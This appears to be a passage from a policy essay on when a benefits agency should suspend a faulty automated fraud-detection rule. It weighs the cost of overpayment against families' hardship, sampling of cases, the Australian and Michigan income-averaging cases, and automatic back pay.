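Suspending the rule helps everyone at once, including people who did commit fraud. If the agency restores all 5,000 payments of $400 a week until it has reviewed each case, and the average wait is three weeks, an error rate of 40% means it would pay $2.4 million to 2,000 people who were entitled to the money and $3.6 million to 3,000 who were not. At Michigan's error rate of 93%, it would pay about $5.6 million to people who were entitled to it and $0.4 million to people who were not. The agency can bear a loss more easily than a family can bear three weeks without income, which favours suspension even at 40%. Still, an agency head could reasonably hesitate over $3.6 million.

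The agency can avoid much of that cost. It might find documents for 1,500 of the carers in its own files within a day, and could then resume their payments without further review. Reviewers could then start with people who have children or face eviction. For new flags, the agency can let the software keep comparing accounts but stop payments only after a person has examined the bank records. At 100 flags a week, that takes 50 hours of staff time. If the agency instead stopped no payments for a week while it took the sample, it would overpay 60 people by $400 each, or $24,000 in total.

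A sample is unnecessary when the rule itself is unlawful. Averaging income could not establish what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so checking a sample of 100 debts would only have delayed the answer. In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund what people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, without requiring individual appeals. Michigan could likewise have withdrawn every finding based on averaged wages and reissued those that weekly records supported.

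The strongest argument against making suspension easy is that organised fraudsters could file objections in bulk to disable a rule that catches them. The number of objections should therefore not trigger suspension. The agency could require a sample of cases within five working days whenever it upholds more than, say, a fifth of the objections to a rule, or whenever a lawyer doubts that the rule is lawful. In the second case, the agency should suspend the rule until the lawyer's question is answered. The sample must include people who never objected, since they may have had a weaker case or may never have opened the letter.

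When the agency corrects someone's case, it should pay them what they are owed without requiring an application. If 2,000 people are owed back pay and only half answer a letter inviting them to claim it, the agency would keep the money it owes the other 1,000, who may well include the people who missed the first notice.
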